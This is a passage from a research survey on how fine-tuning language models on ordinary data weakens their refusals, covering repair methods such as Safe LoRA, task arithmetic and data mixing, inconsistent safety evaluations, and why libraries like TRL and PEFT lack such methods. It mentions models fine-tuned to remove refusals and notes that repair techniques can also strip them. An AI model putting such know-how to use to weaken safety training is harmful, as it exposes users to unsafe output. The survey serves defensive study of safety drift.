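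Safe LoRA's results were inconsistent within a single study. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments with 10% harmful data, it reduced harmful answers from 76.7% to 24.4% on mathematics but only from 78.3% to 72.4% on film reviews.

Some methods did well in Seth and colleagues' comparison. Task arithmetic raised the average refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.5% to 96.7% after training on mathematics. A training method called SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, raised it from 51.9% to 93.6% on legal data. Negative preference optimization, a form of unlearning, raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 13.6% to 99.1% after training on code.

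The original models refused about 80% of the harmful prompts, which is lower than these rates, so the methods did more than restore lost behaviour. The average leaves out the harmless prompts that would reveal over-refusal, and each figure comes from a single run.

Repairs can fail badly at the wrong strength. In Seth and colleagues' medical example, fine-tuning cut the refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at a strength of 0.2 raised it to 72.0% and left medical accuracy almost unchanged. At full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5%, and accuracy on medical questions fell from about 50% to 20.7%. The repair takes under three seconds, but a library that offered it with a poor default strength could make its users' models much worse.

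### How much drift is there to prevent?

A safety method is worth its cost only if ordinary fine-tuning would have weakened the model. Seth and colleagues gave 16 combinations of model and harmless dataset the same training, and measured the change in the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
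| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The changes are in percentage points. A safety method has little benefit when these models are trained on mathematics. Training on code removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals but almost none of the Qwen model's, so a maintainer can't just switch a method on whenever the dataset contains code.

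Seth and colleagues' results for mathematics differ sharply from those of Alssum and colleagues, whose model answered 66% of harmful requests after training on the same collection of school problems. Seth and colleagues used released chat models, while Alssum and colleagues used a base model that they had aligned with 10,000 examples, and that limited safety training was probably easier to remove. If so, the experiment by Alssum and colleagues overstates how much the methods would help someone who downloads an ordinary chat model. Alssum and colleagues also took the safety examples from the dataset they had used for alignment, an advantage that such a user wouldn't have.

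Drift can be large in one subject and hardly visible elsewhere. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unfair lending, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair raised the general refusal rate above its original level, so a bank that checked only that rate would conclude that the repair had worked, but 91.7% of answers still contained the biased justifications.

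### Safety scores that change on their own

Even a user who tests the model may get a misleading result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. They gave each version 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests after one training run and 82% after another.

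Some of this variation arises because a model run at a temperature above zero picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues show one model scolding a user who asked for insults against Asian students, then writing racist abuse in reply to the same request. Results from repeated tests of a single model varied more after fine-tuning than before.

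The program that grades the answers can also be wrong. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a Qwen model that was trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and then often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, labelled many of these replies harmful, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, but its score made it look less safe.

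The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and found that it became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues similarly found that a medical model refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

Fraser and colleagues recommend several training runs for any claim that one method is safer than another. For the ten-hour job, five runs with a method and five without would take 100 hours. A maintainer checking a default on four models and five datasets would need 200 runs, or 2,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,000 at the assumed rental price. A user who only wants to know whether one finished model is safe can instead test that model several times.

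On OpenAI's hosted service, one training run cost Fraser and colleagues $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated the training only on Alpaca.

### Do gentler settings solve the problem?

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the drift is avoidable because it comes from poor training settings. They reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, without losing utility, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They then proposed weight averaging to preserve more of the original safety. Neither method needs safety data or adds much to the cost of a single run.

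Gentle settings are not enough for every dataset. Seth and colleagues trained for one pass with LoRA and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the lower of the two rates Qi and colleagues compared, and still measured the losses of up to 64.5 points in the table above. They didn't try harsher settings, so the gentle ones may still have reduced the losses.

Fraser and colleagues used the same learning rate with batches of 64 examples, and harmful answers increased substantially in every open-weight model they trained on the original Dolly or Alpaca data. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, safety fell only slightly overall, and with Dolly's questions it improved at first. The content of the data therefore seems to matter more than the training process. However, their paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while its links lead to the base versions. If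 they trained the base versions, some of the increase in harmful answers may have come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing their refusals.

Shorter training is not reliably safer either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning. With the original Dolly and Alpaca data, however, Fraser and colleagues found that harmful answers either kept increasing or stayed at the higher level. A rule such as "stop after one pass" would have made models safer in some of these experiments and less safe in others.

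Kim and colleagues also measured safety by searching answers for typical refusal words. This method counts a nonsensical answer as unsafe and can miss a harmful answer that begins with an apology, so their figures may not match those of a careful grader.

There is even less evidence for weight averaging. The printed formula gives the original weights almost no influence after a few steps, and neither Alssum and colleagues nor Li, Liu and colleagues included the method in their comparisons. Alssum, who also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, later used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of only five examples. Gentler settings alone might have reduced the 66% rate of harmful answers in that experiment, but the researchers did not test this.

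A maintainer could still reasonably document gentler settings as a first step. They add no training time if they suit the task. But if the user has to try every combination of three learning rates and two batch sizes, a ten-hour job takes sixty hours.

### Price or doubt?

Uncertain benefit explains the omission of most specialised methods better than the work or computation they require. Safe LoRA and task arithmetic are among the least demanding, and both can cause large losses with the wrong settings. Lisa, which takes more work to build into a trainer, failed in two of three comparisons. A maintainer who made any of these methods a default would be responsible for the failures, and many users would gain nothing because their models would have stayed safe anyway. This explanation is an inference from the test results, since none of these studies collected maintainers' reasons for leaving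 a method out.

Compute matters in two cases. It counts against methods that double the training time, and it limits testing of whether any method works across many models. Doubt about this persists partly because the tests would take thousands of GPU-hours and no single user has a reason to run them.

Data mixing fits this explanation less well. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments with harmful data, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 77–87% to 6–7% on all three tasks and lowered task performance by at most one point. It needs about 5% more training time and no new software. The main risk is over-refusal, which earlier research found increased when the share of safety data exceeded 5%. Neither the extra training time nor the test results give a maintainer a strong reason to leave out even a documented example of data mixing, so something else must explain why TRL's manual doesn't cover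 it.

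## How does a method get into a library and become its default?

Before TRL or PEFT can include a method, someone has to write the code, propose it to the maintainers and show that people want it. The maintainers then weigh how many people use it against the work of maintaining it. TRL's recent defaults include a more accurate version of an existing penalty and a loss that gives the same result with less memory. Most safety methods are harder to justify as defaults because they deliberately change what the model learns, and many need extra data or a second model. A documented example of mixing refusals into the training data would be much easier for maintainers to accept, but it is unclear whether anyone has proposed one.

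### What the maintainers ask for

In *Contribute to PEFT*, Hugging Face tells contributors to open an issue, a public request on GitHub, before implementing a new method so that PEFT's maintainers can comment early. Contributors also have to link to the paper and give some evidence of general interest in the method. Good experimental results alone aren't enough to show that interest.

TRL has a separate area for new methods. Hugging Face's *Experimental* sets out four steps:

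1. The contributor develops the method outside TRL.
2. Once it is ready for early users, it moves into `trl.experimental`, which is part of the package that everyone installs.
3. The contributor adds tests and a short example.
4. If the interface proves stable and there is clear interest from users, the method moves into the main library.

In the main library, a change that breaks users' code has to wait for a new major version, while experimental code can change or disappear in any release without warning. Bugs in experimental code may go unfixed until the method is promoted, and Hugging Face advises against relying on this code in production.

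Hugging Face explains the split as a response to the pace of research. If TRL excluded immature methods, it would become irrelevant within months, but if it put them all in the main library, other projects would break whenever a method turned out not to work. Promotion depends on how much maintenance a method needs relative to how much people use it, though Hugging Face doesn't give a threshold. A method can qualify because many people use it or because it is easy to maintain.

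A safety method could therefore enter the experimental area long before anyone had resolved the doubts about its benefits. However, the area's weak guarantees are a bigger problem for safety methods than for most features. A user will probably notice if a bug in an experimental trainer ruins a model's mathematics, but when a bug stops a safety method from working, the model may still do its task well, and the user will wrongly believe that its refusals are intact.

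Maintainers can also demote a method. When TRL's maintainers created the experimental area, Hugging Face listed its contents as "Nothing here yet", and the maintainers later moved existing features into it. The table draws on the paper index and on Hugging Face's release notes, *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* and *Releases*.

| Feature | Earlier position | Later position |
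|---|---|---|
| ORPO and CPO, two forms of preference training | Headline additions in TRL 0.8.2 | Experimental |
| XPO, another form of preference training | Main library | Experimental |
| Judges, which compare or grade a model's answers | Main library | Experimental |
| KTO, which learns from answers marked as liked or disliked | Experimental, but a candidate for promotion in March 2026 | Main library, in the development version after 1.10.0 |

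The judges are the closest of these to a safety test. TRL's maintainers introduced a common interface for all the ways of evaluating a model's answers, but Hugging Face admits that the interface "was never really used" because it didn't match how people worked. In hindsight, the maintainers would have shipped the individual judges without it. A contributor who wanted TRL to test refusals would therefore do better to offer one specific test than a general framework for safety evaluation.

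### The chunked loss

The history of TRL's supervised loss shows how a feature can become a default with little risk to users. To compute the ordinary loss, the trainer scores every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. For eight texts of 2,048 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 524 million scores, or 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes per score.

The loss is a sum over positions, so the trainer can split the positions into groups and add up the results:

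$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = -\sum_{c}\;\sum_{t \in c} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here *c* stands for one group, or chunk. With chunks of 1,024 positions, the trainer needs only about 131 megabytes for the scores at any one time. It also skips positions that don't count towards the loss, such as the tokens of the user's prompt.

An apparently older copy of Hugging Face's manual lists only two losses, the ordinary one, which is the default, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning. By version 1.12.0, the default was the chunked loss. Maintainers can check this kind of change by computing both losses on the same data and confirming that they match apart from rounding. They can't check a safety method this way, because it is meant to produce a different model.

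Even this change caused a conflict. According to Hugging Face, the chunked loss doesn't work with Liger Kernel, a set of faster routines for graphics processors, so TRL uses the ordinary loss when the user turns Liger Kernel on. TRL's maintainers evidently don't require a default to work with every other feature, as long as the software can fall back safely.

### A default that changes the result

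TRL's reinforcement-learning trainers have a default that does affect the trained model. To apply the penalty for moving away from a reference model, they estimate the distance from sampled answers. An earlier version of the model may have written those answers, which biases the estimate. A correction from the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies each token's contribution by

$$\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

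where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the version that wrote the answer. If the current model is twice as likely to produce a token, that token counts double. Hugging Face credits a contributor called jlcanta with adding the correction, and Hugging Face now enables it by default, though it has an effect only if the user turns the penalty on.

TRL's maintainers will therefore accept a default that changes the result, at least when a mathematical argument shows that it estimates the intended quantity better. They can follow that argument without training a model. But the case for adding 5% refusals to every dataset depends on experiments whose results have varied across models and tasks.

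### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) changes the loss to help the model generalise beyond its training examples. It multiplies the loss for each token by the probability that the model already gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)\,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The function sg, short for stop-gradient, makes the trainer treat the probability as a constant when it computes the parameter update. A token with a probability of 0.9 has 90% of its usual influence on the update, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 1%, so the model learns less from tokens it gave a low probability.

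Hugging Face gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 256 examples, which are close to the settings in the original paper. DFT is still off by default. Someone who wants a model to learn unfamiliar facts or an unusual writing style may not want it to learn less from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

The safety loss that protects the first few tokens of an answer also weights each token's gradient, so a contributor could offer it as another value of `loss_type`. The trainer would need a second pass to get the aligned model's probabilities, but TRL's preference trainers already do this to compare a model with a reference. The code would be longer than DFT's, but TRL's maintainers have accepted more complicated features.

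### Bias-corrected averaging

Hugging Face added BEMA, the bias-corrected average described earlier, to TRL as a callback, without having to change the trainer itself. The code came from the repository of BEMA's inventors, Adam Block and Cyril Zhang, who had released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. By default, the callback keeps its copy of the weights in the computer's main memory to avoid filling the graphics processor's memory.

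According to *EMA Without the Lag* (2025), small batches can make the quality of a model's answers swing widely during fine-tuning. BEMA smooths out these swings while correcting for the lag of an ordinary moving average:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha_t(\theta_t - \theta_0) + \theta_{\text{EMA},t}$$

$\theta_0$ are the starting weights, $\theta_t$ the current weights, $\theta_{\text{EMA},t}$ their ordinary moving average, and $\alpha_t$ the size of the correction. If a weight started at 0, is now 10, and has an average of 4, then BEMA with $\alpha_t = 0.5$ gives 9, which removes most of the average's pull towards the starting point.

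Kim and colleagues relied on that pull to preserve refusals, so BEMA could be worse for safety than the ordinary average they studied, though smoother training might help in some other way. None of the safety experiments described earlier used BEMA.

TRL's BEMA callback shows that the library can accommodate weight averaging. Someone could also write Kim and colleagues' version as a callback after resolving the doubt about its printed formula.

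### Has anyone proposed Safe LoRA?

Safe LoRA has spread through research code rather than the main libraries. Hsu and colleagues published it in 2024 with their own repository. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing safety methods, includes it, and Seth and colleagues added it to SafeTune in 2026.

Safe LoRA's absence from the TRL and PEFT manuals is not evidence that the maintainers rejected it, because the manuals also leave out methods that nobody proposed. It is unclear whether anyone has asked the maintainers to add Safe LoRA or, if so, what they answered.

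If nobody has proposed adding Safe LoRA to PEFT, someone could start by opening an issue. If the maintainers have turned it down, their reasons would show what a contributor needs to fix. Since PEFT already includes a similar repair, the maintainers might mainly ask who would use this one. Two research toolkits include Safe LoRA, which is evidence of interest among researchers but only weak evidence of demand from people who fine-tune models for their work.

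The method is described as a "one-liner patch", and the user may need only one extra line, but the software has to load two more sets of weights, match each layer of the update to the right matrices, apply the threshold and save the result. Maintainers would then have to keep this working as new models arrived with differently named or structured layers.

### Where safety methods cause extra work

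**Replacing the trainer.** Lisa needs its own training loop. TRL's maintainers prefer separate trainers to shared parent classes, even if this means duplicating code. According to Hugging Face, large parts of the GRPO and RLOO reinforcement-learning trainers are almost identical line by line. A Lisa trainer in TRL would probably be a near-copy of the supervised trainer, and the maintainers would have to make many fixes in both.

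A safety loss can also undo other improvements. Dark experience replay, for example, compares the model's scores for all possible next tokens with stored ones. A simple implementation would hold all these scores in memory, which the chunked loss avoids. To keep the memory savings, the contributor would also have to write a chunked version of the safety penalty.

Many users save memory by loading a model in quantised form, with each weight rounded to one of a few values. This can ruin methods that subtract one model from another. Suppose a weight is 0.349 in the base model and 0.351 in the aligned model, a difference of 0.002. If the software rounds to the nearest tenth, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4, and the difference grows to 0.1. Weights of 0.312 and 0.308 would both become 0.3, and the difference would vanish. Real quantisation is more refined, but it creates errors of the same kind.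 For Safe LoRA or task arithmetic, the user should therefore compute the difference from the unrounded models, which means downloading and storing larger files.

TRL can divide a model's weights among several graphics processors. Weight averaging still works, since each processor can average its own share. A-GEM is harder to run this way because it needs the dot product of two gradients over all the trained parameters. The processors have to combine their partial results before any of them can correct its gradient. Safe LoRA avoids this because the user can run it on one machine after training.

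**Other tools.** A method that works in TRL can fail when Unsloth has modified the code underneath. Lyngkhoi and colleagues had to deal with this in their toolkit, AlignTune. When the user chooses TRL, AlignTune sets three switches that block Unsloth's changes, and it loads Unsloth only when a job needs it. Even so, one reinforcement-learning method in AlignTune works only with TRL. A new method can be run with or without each of quantisation, Unsloth, LoRA and a second processor, which makes 16 set-ups to test.

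These difficulties rarely rule a method out. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, some methods already in PEFT don't support quantised models, and others can't be merged into the original weights. A safety method could be added with similar restrictions. They would matter much more if the method were the default, because they would affect users who hadn't chosen a method.

### The easier case of data mixing

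Mixing refusals into the dataset avoids nearly all of this work. The trainer, the loss and the model stay the same, so the method works with quantisation, Unsloth and any number of processors. A contributor would only have to write an example that combines a safety dataset with the user's own.

TRL's paper index already has entries of this kind. One covers a method that trains only on preference pairs that pass a statistical filter. TRL doesn't include the filter, but the entry shows where to put a filter function, followed by the ordinary training code. Another covers a method that repeatedly generates new answers and trains on them, with a note that TRL "does not automate that loop". A page on mixing refusals into training data could be just as short, with advice on the share of safety data and a warning about over-refusal.

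Integration therefore can't explain why TRL lacks such a page. More likely, nobody has written one or shown the maintainers that users want it, though no direct evidence confirms this. Researchers also have little to gain from writing one. Data mixing is an old technique that their papers usually use as a baseline, while CPO and BEMA were new methods whose inventors benefited when other people used them.

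### SafeTuneBed

Two groups have packaged safety methods in their own libraries. One library, SafeTuneBed, from the universities of Waterloo and Toronto, is mainly for researchers. Hossain and colleagues built it so that methods could be compared on the same tasks. They had looked at 24 recent safety methods and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared.

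To add a method to SafeTuneBed, a researcher writes a class with one required function, `train`, which takes a dataset and returns a fine-tuned model. For Lisa, this function calls Lisa's own trainer. Researchers can therefore add existing code quickly, but this doesn't make Lisa an option in an ordinary TRL run. SafeTuneBed can also put test results into a table ready for a paper.

Each method in SafeTuneBed also has a list of settings for each dataset. The basic LoRA runs make 10 passes over the data for dialogue summaries, 20 for film reviews and 50 for school mathematics, while TRL's default is three. Researchers can tune settings this way because they know the datasets in advance, but a library's maintainers have to choose a default that works on private company data they will never see.

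The toolkit's demonstration also gives a reason not to choose a default based on tests with harmful data. When 30% of the training examples were harmful, Lisa preserved safety better than plain LoRA. It did worse when the training data was harmless, as careless users' data mostly is. Up to 39% of its answers to harmful requests then contained no refusal phrase, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine.

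### SafeTune's interface and licence

SafeTune is closer to a tool that a company could use before releasing a model. Seth and colleagues, at the company Lexsi Labs, gave all its methods the same basic pattern. The user loads the models, chooses a method, runs it and calls `evaluate()`. The command for the main step depends on when the method acts:

- `apply()` repairs a finished model.
- `train()` replaces ordinary fine-tuning.
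- `unlearn()` trains a finished model to stop producing harmful material.
- `calibrate()` prepares a steering method and attaches it to the model.

Users who don't write Python can run all of SafeTune except steering from the command line. For example, `safetune patch` repairs a model that TRL has just trained, without changing TRL. SafeTune can also upload a repaired model to Hugging Face only once it meets chosen safety thresholds. This works like the test on a hosted service, except that the company sets its own rules and can ignore the result.

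Even with SafeTune's interface, the example repairs require the user to load three models: the fine-tuned one, the original, and an extra-safe version of the original. Lexsi Labs made the extra-safe versions by further training on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and is releasing them in stages. Someone whose model isn't covered would have to find a suitable pair of original and extra-safe models or train the extra-safe one, which turns a repair of a few seconds into a much larger job.

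SafeTune's licence is a more basic obstacle to merging it into TRL. Hugging Face distributes TRL under Apache-2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the code. SafeTune's licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audits, but forbids commercial exploitation and any use that weakens the safety of deployed models. Companies can negotiate a separate commercial licence. TRL's maintainers couldn't copy SafeTune's code and release it under Apache-2.0 without Lexsi Labs' permission.

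Seth and colleagues chose this licence to limit misuse, because the techniques that repair a model's refusals can also remove them. The restrictions probably limit adoption more than misuse. An attacker willing to break the law won't obey a software licence and doesn't need SafeTune to remove a model's refusals, but a company that obeys licences has to negotiate before it can use SafeTune commercially.

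The licence covers SafeTune's code but not the ideas in the papers it draws on. A contributor could write a new version of task arithmetic or Safe LoRA from the published formulas, or reuse the original researchers' code if its licence allowed, and offer it to PEFT under an open licence. Lexsi Labs has documented where SafeTune's versions differ from the original descriptions, and the contributor would have to repeat some of that checking.

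TRL's manual could also link to SafeTune without copying any code, as it already has pages on outside tools such as Unsloth and RapidFire AI. A link would make SafeTune a documented example for TRL's users, although those at companies would still need to settle the licensing terms before using it on a commercial model.

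## What do people who fine-tune models know, want and document?

People who publish fine-tuned models rarely write about safety. Two researchers examined 1,298 description pages for small fine-tuned models in a January 2026 census, and only 147 mentioned safety. Surveys show that developers who build on existing models worry about harmful output. But no published survey seems to cover whether they know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, whether they test for it, or what trade-offs they would accept to prevent it. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that demand for safety methods is low because developers don't know about this effect.

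### A census of small fine-tuned models

Anyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face can describe it on a page called a model card. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, searched these cards for models on which to try a new repair. They began with text-generation models of 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024, and picked the four with the most fine-tuned versions: Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They then narrowed the field in three steps:

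1. They collected the models tagged as fine-tuned versions or adapters of these four, which gave 2,688.
2. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words about fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" or "refusal".
3. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer four yes-or-no questions about each card.

| Does the card document... | Yes | Share of 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| the task? | 1,067 | 82% |
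| the training method? | 1,060 | 82% |
| the dataset? | 362 | 28% |
| safety-related intentions or measures? | 147 | 11% |

Only 65 cards got a yes on all four. The 147 cards are 5.5% of all 2,688 models. That is probably a better estimate for the whole group, because the filter kept cards with words like "safety", and the ones it dropped are unlikely to discuss the subject. The share of filtered cards was slightly higher for fine-tuned versions of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, at 324 of 2,322 (14%).

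Even these figures overstate how many people tried to keep their models safe, because a card that advertises the removal of refusals also counts as documenting safety. Han and Takahashi picked eight fine-tuned versions of larger models for further tests. Five had a safety note, but the developers of four of those had set out to make the model refuse less.

However, someone may test a model without documenting the test. The census also misses models that companies keep private, such as customer-service chatbots, so it covers hobbyists and researchers better than businesses.

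### How much had the models drifted?

Han and Takahashi tested some of the small models on five sets of harmful or manipulative prompts and on three sets of harmless prompts that a model might refuse by mistake. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each fine-tuned model and the aligned model from the same family. A negative safety figure means the fine-tuned model was less safe.

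| Model | Purpose | Safety note | Safety score | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis | Conversation, trained on safety data | Yes | −14.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama: Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | No | −5.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama: code-instruct | Writing code | No | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| Llama: CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama: Abliterated | Removing refusals | Yes | −1.9 | +2.0 |
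| Llama: APIGen | Calling software functions | Yes | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama: Vikhr | Following instructions step by step | No | +6.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | No | −13.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | No | −2.7 | +18.6 |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | Acting as a safety filter | Yes | +0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | Yes | +18.5 | +29.7 |

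Whether a model's card mentioned safety was a poor guide to how its safety changed. The Llama model trained on NVIDIA's safety data had the largest drop in safety, while another Llama model became safer although its card didn't mention safety. The average drop for the Llama models was 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi report 4.9, but they include Meta's original base model, which wasn't fine-tuned from the aligned model. The Qwen models became slightly safer on average, and much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

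These averages don't show how much drift is typical on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, mostly from the best-documented cards, and deliberately mixed ordinary projects with unsafe ones. They acknowledge that the sample is biased towards publicly documented models.

The scores are also doubtful. One model had its refusals removed and another was trained on harmful data, yet each lost less than three points. One possible reason is that the researchers gave every model a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests. Lyu and colleagues found that such a prompt can restore many refusals, so models running without one might do worse. The grading was also inconsistent, since the three language models that judged each answer all agreed on only 22% of the repaired models' answers. The repair's estimated safety benefit on the small Llama models was 8.5 points by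 majority vote, but slightly below zero using either of two judges alone.

### What model cards leave out

Broader studies of model cards also find little about safety. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) measured how much of a standard inventory was filled in for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. The inventory had a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and datasets for 39%. It had an intended use for none, which suggests that the method missed existing text, so the safety figure may also be too low.

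Popular models have fuller cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular models' cards had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of 100 cards gave the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Many also mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in detail.

A heading about risk often has nothing useful under it. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that in July 2024, about 64,000 of the 450,000 cards on Hugging Face had a risk section, but only 2,672 of these sections were unique. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares two snapshots:

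| Snapshot | Cards with a risk section | Cards with actual risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 4,546 | 4,179 |
| Up to 2024 | 64,116 | 9,668 |

The number of risk sections grew fourteenfold, while the number with real information roughly doubled. Perhaps many uploaders used a template that supplied the heading and never filled in the section. This is a problem for proposals to improve documentation by asking people to write more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), for example, proposes a checklist with boxes for how a model's safety compares with its base model's and whether it was tested for safety degradation. These are the right questions for safety drift, but many people would probably leave the boxes blank. A training tool that ran the test and wrote the result into the card would avoid this.

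The advice in model cards can be unhelpful or even risky. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) analysed 108 suggestions to developers who reuse a model. About 30% recommended assessing the risks of the developer's own application, and about 15% recommended fine-tuning the model further. The latter suggestions present fine-tuning as a way to reduce risk, although it can also weaken refusals. The card for StableBeluga-13B recommends "safety testing and tuning", which is better advice if developers test the model after tuning it.

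### What developers say in surveys

The most relevant survey covers developers who build software on pre-trained models, whether or not they fine-tune them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 16 developers and then surveyed 86 more through Prolific, an online research platform.

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Risks in the fine-tuning data are very or extremely important | 97% |
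| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output is very or extremely important | 78% |
| Testing for failures in the model's behaviour is a low priority | 16% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge are a challenge | 86% |
| Missing benchmarks and evaluation methods are a challenge | 85% |
| Lack of staff is a challenge | 83% |
| Lack of money and time is a challenge | 74% |
| Trade-offs between performance and preventing failures are a challenge | 64% |

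In the interviews, developers were concerned about fine-tuning data that were biased, inappropriate or private. This doesn't mean that they knew about drift. A developer with this concern might check a dataset like Dolly, find nothing objectionable and conclude that training on it was safe.

Some respondents outside the 16% might also miss a loss of refusals. Most respondents reported testing for failures in the model's behaviour, but the interviews showed that their methods varied widely. One developer picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. An informal check like this could easily miss that a model refuses fewer requests about fraud if it still refuses requests for insults. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, describes them as moving from ad-hoc "vibe checks" towards systematic evaluation.

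Some developers also rely on the reputation of the original model's maker. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". The school-chatbot developer described by Qi and colleagues makes the same mistake of trusting the maker's reputation.

The answer about trade-offs is the closest evidence on whether developers would give something up for safety. One interviewee complained of often having to sacrifice other things to make a model safer. But respondents were asked only whether such trade-offs were a challenge, not how much accuracy or computing time they would give up, so a maintainer can't tell from the survey whether users would accept data mixing if it added 5% to training time.

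A more recent survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), received answers from 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Each chose three main worries from a list of 11, which didn't include loss of refusals. Publishers most often chose hidden bias, contaminated data and performance below what the developers had claimed, at 32% each. Users most often chose disappointing performance, at 42%. When respondents described technical problems in their own words, publishers mostly wrote about incompatible software and hardware, and users about missing documentation and poor performance.

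In the same survey, only 22% of publishers reported documenting at least four-fifths of their models completely. When asked what often or always got in the way, 64% cited time pressure, 28% cited little demand for detailed documentation, and 15% cited a feeling that it was unnecessary. Publishers who leave safety out of a card may therefore be short of time rather than indifferent to it.

Small samples limit what these surveys can show. With 50 publishers, the margin of error can be as large as 14 percentage points, even if the people who replied were typical. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 385 replies. Ajibode and colleagues got replies from about 7% of the publishers they invited. At that rate, 385 replies would require about 5,400 invitations, which means writing to nearly all of the 5,981 publishers for whom they found public email addresses.

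Three other studies could have included a few questions about models' refusals before and after fine-tuning. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) interviewed 11 people who fine-tune, customise or deploy language models, and eight developers of the underlying software, about general needs and bugs. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) asked organisations about governance and risk management, and separated those that modify other companies' models from those that use them unchanged. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) asked practitioners how they prevent, discover and address problems with AI.

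### What a beginner reads first

The manual page for TRL's supervised trainer opens with a brief introduction, followed by the Capybara example described earlier. A beginner can copy this program and start training before reading any warning about refusals.

Hugging Face's online course begins by explaining that fine-tuning turns pre-trained models into "assistant-like models that can better understand and respond to user prompts". This describes a base model gaining new abilities, and gives a beginner no reason to suspect that an assistant-like model could lose something in training. But the course's example starts from a released DeepSeek model that can already answer questions.

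One of the manual's later examples uses a medical question about a patient with sudden weakness and a swollen leg to show how to arrange a dataset with separate prompts and answers. A warning would fit naturally here, since fine-tuning on medical data lowered refusal rates in Seth and colleagues' tests.

Hugging Face warns users about problems in some tutorials, such as a video in its community list whose code uses two outdated features. Outdated code usually produces an error message, so users complain and maintainers find out. But no error message appears when a fine-tuned model no longer refuses some requests, so its owner may have nothing to report.

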